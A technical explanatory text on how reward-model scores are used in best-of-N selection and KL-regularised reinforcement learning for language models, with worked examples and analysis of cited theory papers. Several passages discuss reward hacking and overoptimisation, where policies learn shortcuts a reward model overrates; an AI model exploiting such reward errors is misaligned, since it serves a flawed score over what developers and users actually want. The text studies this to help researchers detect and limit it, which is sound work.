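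For two candidates, the probability of picking the first is σ((r1 − r2)/T), the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model. Take N = 2 and T = 1. If the candidates are y2 and y3, A picks y3 with probability σ(1) = 0.73 and B picks it with probability σ(3) = 0.95. Adding up all the possible pairs gives these results, rounded to two places:

| Method and reward model | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
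| Plain best-of-2, any of A to D | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Soft best-of-2, A or D | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Soft best-of-2, B | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Soft best-of-2, C | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The per-prompt offset still cancels, so D matches A, but the scale and spacing of the scores now matter. B at T = 3 gives the same results as A at T = 1, so a developer can correct for a scale that is the same for every prompt by changing the temperature. No single temperature can correct for a scale that varies from prompt to prompt, or for C's different spacing.

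Subtracting a penalty from the score has a similar effect. Suppose a developer wants shorter answers and takes 1.5 points off y3, the only long one. A's scores become 0, 1 and 0.5, which puts y2 on top, while B's become 0, 3 and 4.5, so y3 stays on top. With N = 2, the probability of returning y3 falls to 0.7² − 0.5² = 0.24 under A but remains 0.36 under B. The penalty would need to be three times as large to have the same effect on B. Without the penalty, C gives the same results as A, but with it, C's scores become 0, 0.1 and 0.5, and y3 stays on top.

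Converting scores to ranks before subtracting anything restores the invariance. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, use this conversion to decide whether a second batch of responses is worth the extra computation and waiting time. They replace each score with F(y), which is 0.5, 0.8 and 1 for the three responses under all four reward models, so the same penalty for time can apply to every prompt. This discards the size of the gaps between scores, so a response at the 99th percentile gets the same value whether it is far better than the median response or only slightly better.

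### Is best-of-N the best way to use an imperfect reward model?

Two theoretical papers disagree about whether best-of-N is optimal. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) finds it suboptimal, while Sriraman and Block find it optimal with a well-chosen N. Much of the disagreement arises because the papers measure different things.

Huang and colleagues measure the reward model's error by ε², its mean squared error on responses from the reference policy. They measure the outcome by regret, which is how far the average true reward of the returned responses falls short of what a comparison policy π\* achieves. Regret also depends on coverage,

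C = E[π\*(y) / π_ref(y)], with y drawn from π\*,

where π_ref is the reference policy. C is large when the comparison policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces. They prove that no selection method can guarantee a regret below ¼ · √(C · ε²). For best-of-N, their upper bound is, up to a constant factor,

R_max · C · log(R_max/ε) / N + √(N · ε²),

where R_max is the highest possible true reward. The first term falls as N grows, because a good response is more likely to be among the draws. The second rises, because more draws also give more chances of finding a response that the reward model overrates. With the best N, the bound is roughly proportional to ε^(2/3), compared with ε for the limit on all methods. If ε is 0.01 and we ignore the other factors, that is 0.046 against 0.01. They also construct problems on which no choice of N does better.

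Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, aims to return y with probability

π_ref(y | x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − λ(x)) / β),

where β controls how cautious the method is and λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a suitable β it reaches the limit up to a constant, and its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. But it does depend on the scale of the scores. With β = 1 and unlimited draws, A gives the three responses probabilities of 0.15, 0.39 and 0.46, while B gives 0, 0.24 and 0.76. D gives the same probabilities as A because λ(x) absorbs the offset.

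Sriraman and Block measure the reward model by its pairwise error, written ε_pw here, and the outcome by win rate. The win rate is the probability that the returned response has a higher true reward than a fresh response from the reference policy, with ties counting half. They also use a different measure of coverage,

E_M = E[max(0, π\*(y)/π_ref(y) − M)], with y drawn from the reference policy,

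which is the part of the comparison policy that exceeds M times the reference policy. Up to a constant, best-of-N's shortfall in win rate is at most

N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N / log(1/ε_pw).

They then prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below the smallest value of M · ε_pw + E_M over all M, again up to a constant. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is therefore optimal apart from a logarithmic factor. If N is too large, best-of-N still picks responses that the reward model overrates.

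Best-of-N discards the spacing of the scores. Whether this loses anything depends on what we assume about the reward model and how we measure the outcome. If the model's squared error is small, the spacing is roughly right on typical responses, so a method like InferenceTimePessimism can gain from using it, but a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee that the spacing is right. The hard cases in Huang and colleagues' proof involve rare responses whose true rewards differ greatly from their scores. Picking the wrong one can greatly reduce the true reward, but it has little effect on win rate, which counts only how many responses are better or worse. Sriraman and Block show that InferenceTimePessimism's shortfall in win rate can be any number of times larger than that of their own variant of best-of-N. The variant draws N responses and returns a random one from the top N/M, so it uses only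 order, and drawing more responses doesn't make it more selective.

Sriraman and Block acknowledge that the two sets of theorems don't contradict each other. But they also call the suboptimality an artefact of the earlier assumptions, which seems too strong when true reward has meaningful units, such as money saved or tests passed. If responses are either correct or incorrect, the dispute mostly disappears. Win rate is then ½ + ½(p − q), where p is the method's accuracy and q is the reference policy's, so maximising accuracy also maximises win rate. Huang and colleagues also expect best-of-N to be near-optimal in this case.

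Their experiments used tasks of this kind. In one, they drew 8,192 answers per grade-school maths question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism, because they used its best β but did not tune N for best-of-N. Even so, many of the differences across tasks and reward models were not statistically significant.

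### Why a small pairwise error can hide a large loss

Suppose a fifth reward model, E, scores the three responses 0, 2 and 1, which swaps y2 and y3. Its pairwise error is the probability that two draws give one y2 and one y3, which is 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12. With many draws, best-of-N under E almost always returns y2. If the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the true reward of y2 is one point lower than that of y3. If they are 0, 1 and 1,001, it is 1,000 points lower, but the pairwise error is still 0.12 because the true order is the same.

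Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error doesn't limit the loss. Their proof uses a reward model that gives the same top score to every response in a set S, which has total reference probability 1/M, and zero to all other responses. No selection method can use these scores to tell the responses in S apart. The proof takes the responses in S that the method returns most often, up to a small reference probability ε, and makes this subset P worthless while the rest of S is valuable. Only pairs with exactly one member in P count as errors, each with a penalty of ½, so the pairwise error is ε(1 − ε). But when the method picks from S, it picks from P with probability at least εM.

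With M = 10 and ε = 0.001, the pairwise error is about 0.001, and at least 1% of the method's picks from S are worthless. Compared with always picking a valuable response, the average loss is at least 1 point if a valuable response is worth 100 points, and at least 10,000 if it is worth a million. The proof requires true rewards to have no fixed upper limit, since on a scale from 0 to 1 no loss can exceed 1.

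A small squared error does not guarantee a small pairwise error either. In another of their examples, some responses are excellent and the rest differ by at most δ/2, where δ is small, while the reward model makes random errors of plus or minus δ. The squared error is δ², which can be as small as we like, but if one response in ten is excellent, the pairwise error is at least 0.9²/4, or about 20%. Confusing two of the nearly equal responses loses at most δ/2 points, but it counts as a full mistake in the pairwise error.

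### When is order consistency enough?

Order consistency, as mentioned earlier, is the view that a reward model only needs to get the order of the responses right. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their 2024 paper, require that for any two distinct prompt-response pairs,

(r̂(x1, y1) − r̂(x2, y2)) · (r(x1, y1) − r(x2, y2)) > 0,

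where r is the true reward and r̂ the learned one. If it holds, a single increasing function turns the true rewards into the learned ones. Besides sampling-based optimisation, they name contextual bandits, which are problems of choosing an action for each situation, as a use where this is enough.

They are right about plain best-of-N, and the condition is stricter than necessary because it also compares responses to different prompts. If A were the true reward, D would fail the condition because A scores y1 on the first prompt lower than y3 on the second (0 against 2), while D scores it higher (5 against 2). Best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt, so it returns the same responses under A and D.

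The order of the scores is also enough for Sriraman and Block's variant, and for a contextual bandit that can choose the best response to each prompt separately. But if a limited policy has to do worse on some prompts to do better on others, the size of the gains and losses matters. Order is also not enough for soft best-of-N, selection by a score with a penalty subtracted, InferenceTimePessimism, or training with a KL penalty, so the argument doesn't apply to every way of optimising responses.

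A reward model that only has to put responses in the right order can be trained with weaker assumptions about annotators. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are more likely to choose correctly when the gap in quality is larger, but not that the probability follows a logistic curve. They can then train an ordinary classifier, instead of using the Bradley-Terry loss, to predict for each response separately whether the annotator preferred it. The classifier's scores may be spaced differently from Bradley-Terry scores, but this doesn't matter for best-of-N if the order is right.

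### Why average accuracy can still mislead

Pairwise accuracy ignores the same changes as best-of-N, but it also averages over all pairs, and best-of-N with a large N depends mostly on the order of the top responses. For example, accuracy ties E with a sixth model, F, which scores the responses 1, 0 and 2 and so swaps y1 and y2. With true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the average true reward under best-of-N is:

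| N | E (swaps y2 and y3) | F (swaps y1 and y2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 1.19 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.94 |

E is better at N = 2 because the two responses it puts in the wrong order are less common. By N = 4, F is better because it ranks the best response first. Weighting the pairs by their reference probabilities gives E an error of 0.12 and F an error of 0.30, which is the wrong order for large N. E's results also get worse between N = 4 and N = 16, because more draws are more likely to include y2, which E scores above y3.

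A reward model with higher pairwise accuracy can be much worse at best-of-N selection. Suppose a model gives its highest scores to the worst 1% of responses but orders everything else correctly. Its pairwise accuracy is 98%, because only pairs with exactly one of these responses are wrong. But best-of-64 returns one of them with probability 1 − 0.99^64 = 47%, and best-of-256 does so 92% of the time. Another model orders the worse half of the responses at random and gets everything else right. Its accuracy is only 87.5%, but best-of-64 can fail to return the best response only if all 64 draws come from the worse half.

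Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the result of best-of-N as an integral over ranks. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at quantile u of the scores, so that u = 0.99 is the 99th percentile. The average true reward after selection is then

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, from u = 0 to u = 1.

As N grows, the weight N · u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1. If Q never falls as u rises, then V never falls as N rises. Best-of-N can therefore get worse with more draws only if some higher-scoring responses are worse on average than lower-scoring ones. Under E, Q is 0 for the lowest-scoring half of the responses, 2 for the next fifth and 1 for the top 30%. The drop from 2 to 1 explains the decline in the table.

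Gui and colleagues also work out which kinds of error cause such a decline. If the score is a bounded true reward plus independent noise, Gaussian noise never makes best-of-N worse as N grows. With heavy-tailed noise, where extreme errors are more common, the highest scores eventually carry almost no information about true reward, and best-of-N's average true reward returns to that of the reference policy. If the noise is largest on bad responses, even Gaussian noise can make best-of-N worse than random selection. In one simulation where best-of-N got worse with more draws, the reward model still had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

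Failures of this kind were rare with real reward models. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, the few failures were all in code generation. In a separate test on competition maths, a reward model scored only the answers, with the question hidden. The share of correct answers under best-of-N then peaked at N = 4 instead of N = 64, and had fallen by 6 percentage points at N = 256.

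To detect these failures, Gui and colleagues measure how much better the top-scoring responses are than the prompt's average, and use this to decide where to cap N. On held-out data, this measure predicted where a cap would help about as well as rank accuracy did, so the average metric was a reasonable guide in their tests. Neither measure is reliable when N far exceeds the number of responses tested. With 32 responses to a prompt, there is a 72% chance that none is in the top 1%, while best-of-256 usually returns a response in that range.

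## Which changes to the scores alter the best policy under a KL penalty?

Best-of-N only chooses among the language model's responses. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The best policy then depends on the size of the score gaps as well as the order of the scores, because training balances higher scores against the penalty. With a fixed penalty weight β, the only change in the table of classes that always preserves the best policy is a per-prompt offset.

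The penalty uses the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where the sum runs over all responses to the prompt. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For each prompt, training looks for the policy that maximises

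E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

So β is a price, in points of reward per nat of divergence.

### Deriving the best policy

Write each score r as β · log(e^(r/β)). The objective becomes

−β · Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)) ).

The products π_ref · e^(r/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum Z(x) turns them into a policy:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

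In terms of π\*, the objective is β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only best policy. This argument works only if Z(x) is finite, which matters later for scores with extreme outliers.

We can also run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms gives

r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) = β · [log(π\*(y1 | x)/π_ref(y1 | x)) − log(π\*(y2 | x)/π_ref(y2 | x))],

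so anyone who knows β and both policies can work out every score gap within a prompt, but not the offset. Skalse and colleagues prove a multi-step version. A policy that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus of fixed weight determines the reward function up to potential shaping and the redistribution of reward between next states. With single responses, only the per-prompt offset remains, so ideal Bradley-Terry comparisons would determine all that this use needs.

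### What each class of change does

Adding a per-prompt offset c(x) to the scores multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by e^(c(x)/β). This factor cancels, so D and A have the same best policy on every prompt.

Multiplying all scores by the same factor a turns r/β into a · r/β, which equals r/(β/a). Multiplying them by three therefore has the same effect as dividing β by three. The table gives the best policies for the running example, their KL divergence from the reference policy, and their average true reward, again using A's scores as the true rewards. The reference policy's average true reward is 0.7.

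| Reward model and β | y1 | y2 | y3 | KL (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or D, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 1.35 |
| B, β = 1 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.29 | 1.92 |
| B, β = 3 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 1.35 |
| C, β = 1 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 1.42 |
| C, β = 1.19 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 1.30 |

Scaling the scores by a different factor a(x) on each prompt has the same effect as changing the penalty weight to β/a(x) on that prompt, so no single β can undo it. Suppose a developer triples A's scores on the first of two prompts and then adjusts β until the average KL is back at 0.32 nats. The KL is now 0.57 nats on the first prompt and 0.07 on the second. The average true reward is 1.28 instead of 1.35, because the policy diverges too much on the first prompt and too little on the second. The rescaling doesn't change accuracy or within-prompt correlation,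 so neither metric can detect the problem.

Adjusting β cannot undo other order-preserving changes either. Under π\*, the shift in the log-odds of y3 over y2, divided by the shift for y2 over y1, equals (r3 − r2)/(r2 − r1), which does not depend on β. This ratio is 1 for A and 19 for C. At β = 1, the probability of y2 hardly changes under A but falls by half under C, because C scores y2 barely above the worst response. The two models' policies agree only in the limits, where both approach the reference policy as β grows and both put all their probability on y3 as β approaches zero.

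### Why one fixed β misleads

A's scores are the true rewards, so no reward model can be better than A. Yet A comes last if an experimenter trains a policy on each reward model at β = 1 and ranks the models by the policies' average true reward, which is 1.92 for B, 1.42 for C and 1.35 for A. A's score gaps are small relative to the penalty, so its policy moves only a quarter as far from the starting policy as B's does. When the policies are compared at the same KL of 0.32, those trained on A and B both average 1.35 and the one trained on C averages 1.30, which is the right order.

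A large scale can also make an imperfect reward model look worse, because it pushes the policy further from the reference policy, possibly to responses that the reward model overrates. A good reward model with a large scale may then look worse than a mediocre one with a small scale. Either way, comparing reward models at a single β confounds scale with quality.

The remedy is to sweep β for each reward model and plot true reward against KL, or to tune β separately so that all the policies end up at the same KL. Because reward models score on different scales, the vertical axis needs a measure shared by all the policies, such as a gold reward model's score or the win rate according to an independent judge. Adding a per-prompt offset to a reward model's scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, doesn't affect a comparison at equal KL. Scaling the scores differently for different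 prompts does affect it, and should, because it changes what the policy learns from the reward model.

### Reward against KL in experiments

Plots of this kind go back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a gold reward model supply the preference labels in place of people, trained proxy reward models on those labels, and plotted the gold score against KL from the initial policy. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

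R(d) = d · (k1 − k2 · log d), with d = √KL,

where k1 and k2 are fitted constants. It first rises and then falls, with its peak at log d = k1/k2 − 1. A common scale on the proxy's scores should not move this peak much if it only changes how fast the policy travels along the curve. KL rose steadily during training, so checkpoints of one run could trace the curve. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL, but it brought no measurable improvement in gold score at a given KL.

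*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic fit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of preference labels but found no explicit law for its effect.

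Researchers still compare training methods by varying β, the weight of the KL penalty. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) did this to compare a new algorithm with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method) and found that the two methods reached nearly the same reward at each KL. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) did the same for several methods on three datasets and found that its new method reached higher rewards at lower KL.

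*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* goes further and computes the best possible curve without any training. From the formula for π\*, log(π\*/π_ref) = r/β − log Z. Averaging this under π\* and subtracting its average under π_ref gives

E_π\*[r] − E_ref[r] = β · [KL(π\* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π\*)].

For A at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.323 and 0.327, which add up to the gain of 0.65. The paper's claim that this formula disproves the older rule that reward grows with the square root of KL seems too strong. When the policy has moved only a little, the formula reduces to a gain of about s · √(2 · KL), where s is the standard deviation of the scores under the reference policy. For normally distributed scores, this holds however far the policy moves. In the example, it gives 0.63.

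A second formula in the paper is more useful for comparing reward models. If a policy trains on r but we judge it by r\*, the gain is

E_π\*[r\*] − E_ref[r\*] = Cov(r\*, e^(r/β)/Z),

with the covariance taken over responses from the reference policy. One batch of reference responses, scored by each reward model and by a gold reward model, is therefore enough to estimate a whole curve for every candidate. The estimate becomes unreliable when β is small, because a few top-scoring responses then carry almost all the weight.

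It also describes the best policy, which can differ from the one that training finds. In the paper's tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-N came close to the theoretical curve, while PPO and GRPO, a method that compares several responses to each prompt, stayed well below it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) has another example. If a developer makes the trained policy the new reference after each round, the best policy in round i is proportional to π_ref · e^(i · r/β), the same as if the developer had kept the original reference and reduced β to β/i. Yet resetting the reference worked better than using a weaker penalty from the start. That paper's explanation is that resets keep the policy near the region where the reward model had proved reliable in the previous round.

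Two policies with the same KL from the reference can also behave differently. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied β in experiments with Pythia 1B, a small language model, on summaries of Reddit posts. A stronger penalty kept the policy closer to the reference but did not reach the peak gold reward of a method that suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't affect which errors it learns.

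### The log-sigmoid of the centred score

Since spacing affects the best policy, a developer can change the spacing on purpose. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the policy they want. They call a response good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and they aim for

π(y | x) proportional to π_ref(y | x) · P(y is good)^(1/β).

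At β = 1 this is the reference policy's distribution given that the response is good. Matching it to the formula for π\* shows that the score used in training must be log P(y is good). Under the Bradley-Terry model this is

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_0(x)),

where r_0(x) is the reward model's score for the reference response.

The transformation matters most for responses that are already good. Suppose people prefer one response to the reference response 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores differ by log(999) − log(99) = 2.31, so training on the raw scores at β = 1 multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by e^2.31, or about 10. Training on the transformed scores multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. At β = 0.1, the factors are about ten billion and 1.09. A reward model can hardly tell such responses apart reliably, so training on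 the raw scores produces a huge shift based on what may be noise. The transformation changes little among bad responses. At β = 1, going from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the relative probability by about 10 with or without the transformation.

Adding a per-prompt offset still leaves the transformed score unchanged, because r_0(x) shifts by the same amount. Without centring, the offset can change the policy. At β = 1, the plain log σ(r) gives (0.39, 0.34, 0.27) for A, but on the first prompt the policy for D stays at (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), because log σ is nearly flat across D's scores of 5, 6 and 7. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the log-sigmoid without centring gave worse results than raw scores. Centring without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected from the formula for π\*.

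After the transformation, changing β can no longer correct for a common scaling of the scores. With y2 as the reference response, A's transformed gaps are 0.62 (from y1 to y2) and 0.38 (from y2 to y3), while B's are 2.36 and 0.64. The ratio between the two gaps differs for A and B, so no β makes the policies equal. The method relies on score differences that match real preference rates. If a reward model's scores are inflated, the transformed scores of good responses become nearly equal too early as quality rises.

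To test it, Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. For harmlessness, the reference responses were variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they set r_0(x) at the estimated 85th percentile of the scores of 64 sampled responses per prompt. They swept the penalty weight separately for raw and transformed scores. For helpfulness, the weights ran from about 0.09 to 0.29 for raw scores and from 0.02 to 0.14 for transformed ones, so policies trained at the same weight would have ended up at quite different distances from the reference policy.

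The transformed scores gave higher win rates at every level of KL. At roughly equal KL, they also produced fewer responses with very low or very high scores, and fewer shortcuts that the reward model overrates, such as writing everything as a list or telling the user to consult a professional. One of the two evaluations is only partly independent, because it used a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. For helpfulness, it also counted a win when a response beat the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses, which is close to what the transformed score optimises. But the other evaluation, in which a larger PaLM 2 model compared responses with random ones from the starting model, also favoured the transformed scores.

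### Quantiles under the reference policy

Another approach, *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025), discards the original spacing between scores. It replaces each score with the probability that the response beats a fresh sample from the reference policy, counting ties as half. The paper calls this quantile the calibrated reward, but it is unrelated to calibrated preference probabilities. In the running example, all four reward models give calibrated rewards of 0.25 for y1, 0.65 for y2 and 0.9 for y3, so training at β = 0.2 produces the same policy for each, (0.06, 0.28, 0.66).

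As with the conversion to ranks for best-of-N, order-preserving transformations no longer affect the result, because the reward model now determines only the order of the responses, with their spacing set by the reference policy. If there are very many possible responses and no ties, the quantiles of reference responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. One β then produces the same KL and win rate for all prompts, which removes the problem of a per-prompt scale. At β = 0.1, for example, the KL is 1.30 nats on each prompt and the best policy beats the reference policy 90% of the time.

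Balashankar and colleagues then apply a second transformation of their choice, Φ, to the quantile u. Without one, training maximises win rate minus the KL penalty. With Φ(u) = log u, the best policy is proportional to π_ref · u^(1/β), which for β = 1/(N − 1) is exactly the best-of-N distribution. For a model that will be used with best-of-N, they use e^(tu) with a positive t. This puts most of the weight on the top quantiles, since best-of-N will discard the weaker responses. For a model that must withstand an attacker who samples N responses and keeps the worst, they use −e^(tu) with a negative t, which puts most of the weight on the bottom quantiles. Calculations on a simple artificial model suggested t = 5 for best-of-2 and t = 10 for best-of-4, and the same values worked best in their experiments.

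These experiments used PaLM 2 models, with β from 0.01 to 0.09 and 100 reference responses per prompt to estimate the quantiles. Compared with the best existing method, win rates rose by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarisation under best-of-4, and by up to 5% on harmlessness under worst-of-4. The judge was a larger PaLM 2 reward model that agreed with human labels about 77% of the time, so the smaller gains are hard to interpret. For ordinary sampling, the untransformed quantiles did better than the other methods on two tasks and equally well on the third.

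They also plotted scores against quantiles for 100 responses to each of ten prompts. The curves bent by different amounts on different prompts, so the spacing of scores does change from prompt to prompt in real reward models. In a further test, reward models trained on quantiles stayed more accurate than the original models when a phrase such as "Sure", which had always marked the preferred response in training, marked the rejected one instead. This result is less convincing, because exact quantiles preserve the order of the scores and so can't correct a pair that the original model ranks wrongly. The improvement must come from how the new models learned the quantiles.

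A drawback of discarding the gaps is that training uses as much KL on a prompt where all responses are almost equally good as on one where the choice matters. The estimates are also coarse. With 100 samples, the guarantee that Balashankar and colleagues cite puts all the estimated quantiles within 0.14 of their true values with 95% probability. At β = 0.05, an error that large would change a response's weight by a factor of about 15, though real errors are usually smaller. Every response that beats all 100 samples gets a score of 1, so once the policy has moved beyond those samples, the scores no longer distinguish better responses from worse ones.

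### When extreme scores defeat the penalty

Developers add the KL penalty partly to limit the harm from errors in the reward model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as true reward plus an error, and show that whether the penalty can do this depends on the shape of the score distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−kt) with k > 0. If the score distribution is heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any KL budget above zero, some policy within the budget has an average score above M.

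The construction picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of responses scoring above it to c/t. Suppose this probability is t^(−3) under the reference policy, so that scores above t average 1.5t. With c = 10 and t = 1,000, the new policy gives such responses 1% of the time, which raises the average score by about 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Increasing t to 1,000,000 leaves the gain at about 15 points but reduces the KL to 0.0003 nats. If the tail is light, with probability e^(−t) instead, the gain is about 10 points at both thresholds. The KL then stays at about 10 nats because such high scores are far rarer under the reference policy.

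The closed form also fails when the scores have a heavy upper tail, because Z(x) = E_ref[e^(r/β)] is then infinite for every β. The objective has no upper limit, so there is no best policy. If the true reward has a light tail and the extreme scores come from errors, some policies reach huge scores while their true reward is no better than the reference policy's.

Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for light-tailed errors that are independent of true reward. If true reward has no upper limit, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. Without independence, this can fail even if the errors average zero at every level of true reward. In their counterexample, true reward is normally distributed with variance 1, and the score adds noise of variance 4 only when true reward is between −1 and 1. The highest scores then come almost entirely from noise on mediocre responses.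 As we raise the score threshold for keeping responses, the average true reward of those we keep falls back toward zero, the average for all responses.

A metric that uses only the order of the scores cannot distinguish a heavy tail from a light one, because a strictly increasing transformation can turn the first into the second. For instance, taking the logarithm of the scores in the t^(−3) example gives an exponential tail. Quantiles and the centred log-sigmoid both put an upper limit on the scores, which rules out the construction. If scores run from 0 to 1, a policy within 0.0003 nats of the reference can gain at most about 0.012 points. But neither transformation changes the order, so if errors put some responses at the top, a policy that moves far enough from the reference will still favour them, as best-of-N does with heavy-tailed noise.

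Kwa and colleagues also warn against limiting scores when the true reward has a heavy tail. For example, a stock-trading agent rewarded on clipped profits has no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the limits.

Their tests found no clear sign of heavy tails. Scores from Starling 7B, a public reward model, were roughly normally distributed on 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat, as were a smaller reward model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences. Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. A search for sequences that Starling scores highly found nothing worth exploiting. Producing the best sequence found 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. But samples of this size can't rule out a heavy tail that matters only once in a billion responses, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

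Even when errors are heavy-tailed, training may never find the harmful policies, because many other kinds of policy also score well. Kwa and colleagues suspect a different cause for the fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues observed. If errors are light-tailed but depend on the true reward, the responses that the reward model overrates most can be worse than average, in which case the gold score falls as training favours them.

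## Why do reward models with the same ranking train a policy at different speeds?

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty describes the policy that training should eventually reach, but not how long reaching it takes. Developers often stop reinforcement learning after a few passes over the prompts, long before the policy reaches this optimum. A reward model that would eventually produce an excellent policy can therefore give worse results than an inferior one that improves the policy faster.

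### Reward variance and the size of the gradient

Policy gradient methods change the policy's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that raises the average score fastest. For one prompt, that direction is

∇E_π[r] = E_π[(r(x, y) − r̄(x)) · ∇log π(y | x)],

where r̄(x) is the policy's average score on the prompt. Subtracting r̄(x) leaves the expectation unchanged, because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1. If all the responses that the policy is likely to give have nearly the same score, every term in the average is close to zero and the policy hardly moves.

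Reward variance measures this spread:

Var_π(r) = E_π[(r(x, y) − r̄(x))²] = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²],

with y and y′ drawn independently from the policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the length of the gradient is at most the square root of the reward variance times a factor that depends only on the policy. The KL penalty adds nothing to the first step, because the KL divergence is at its minimum when the policy equals the reference.

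Suppose the policy in the running example has one adjustable number (a logit) per response. The gradient for each response is then π(y) · (r(y) − r̄). The last column shows how fast average true reward initially rises, again using A's scores as the true rewards.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Gradient for y1, y2, y3 | Initial rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or D | 0.61 | −0.35, 0.09, 0.26 | 0.20 |
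| B | 5.49 | −1.05, 0.27, 0.78 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.62 | −0.22, −0.10, 0.31 | 0.15 |

Training starts three times as fast with B as with A, but a developer could match B's speed by tripling A's learning rate and dividing β by three. Many training runs also use Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient size, which cancels most of the effect of a common scale factor. Variance limits how fast training can go, but the direction of training depends on which responses get the high scores. C has slightly more variance than A but raises true reward a quarter more slowly, because it makes y2 less likely even though y2 is better than average.

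### What Razin and colleagues proved

Razin and colleagues turned this into a lower bound on training time. They consider gradient flow, which is gradient ascent with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The time until the average reward on a prompt rises by γ is at least

K · (average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average is over the training prompts and uses the starting policy. The constant is

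K = min(1 − e^(−γ/9), 1 − e^(−7/(3β))) / (8 · L² · J²),

where L is the maximum response length and J is the largest sensitivity of the network's outputs to its parameters during training. The bound holds for the true reward as well as the reward model's own scores. A small gradient at the start would not be enough to prove this, since the gradient could grow quickly. The proof shows that the higher derivatives shrink along with it, so the policy can't escape the flat region quickly.

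Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold. But the bound is far too loose to predict actual training times, because its denominator contains a factor of about two million for responses of 512 tokens. It is also only a lower bound on training time, so high variance does not guarantee fast training. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models that reason about images, complements this by proving that the expected improvement from a policy gradient step is at least a constant times the prompt's reward variance. The constant depends on the policy and can be tiny. In the three-response example, the average score rises at a rate between the variance times the smallest response probability and the variance times the largest. For a language model, the smallest probability is practically zero.

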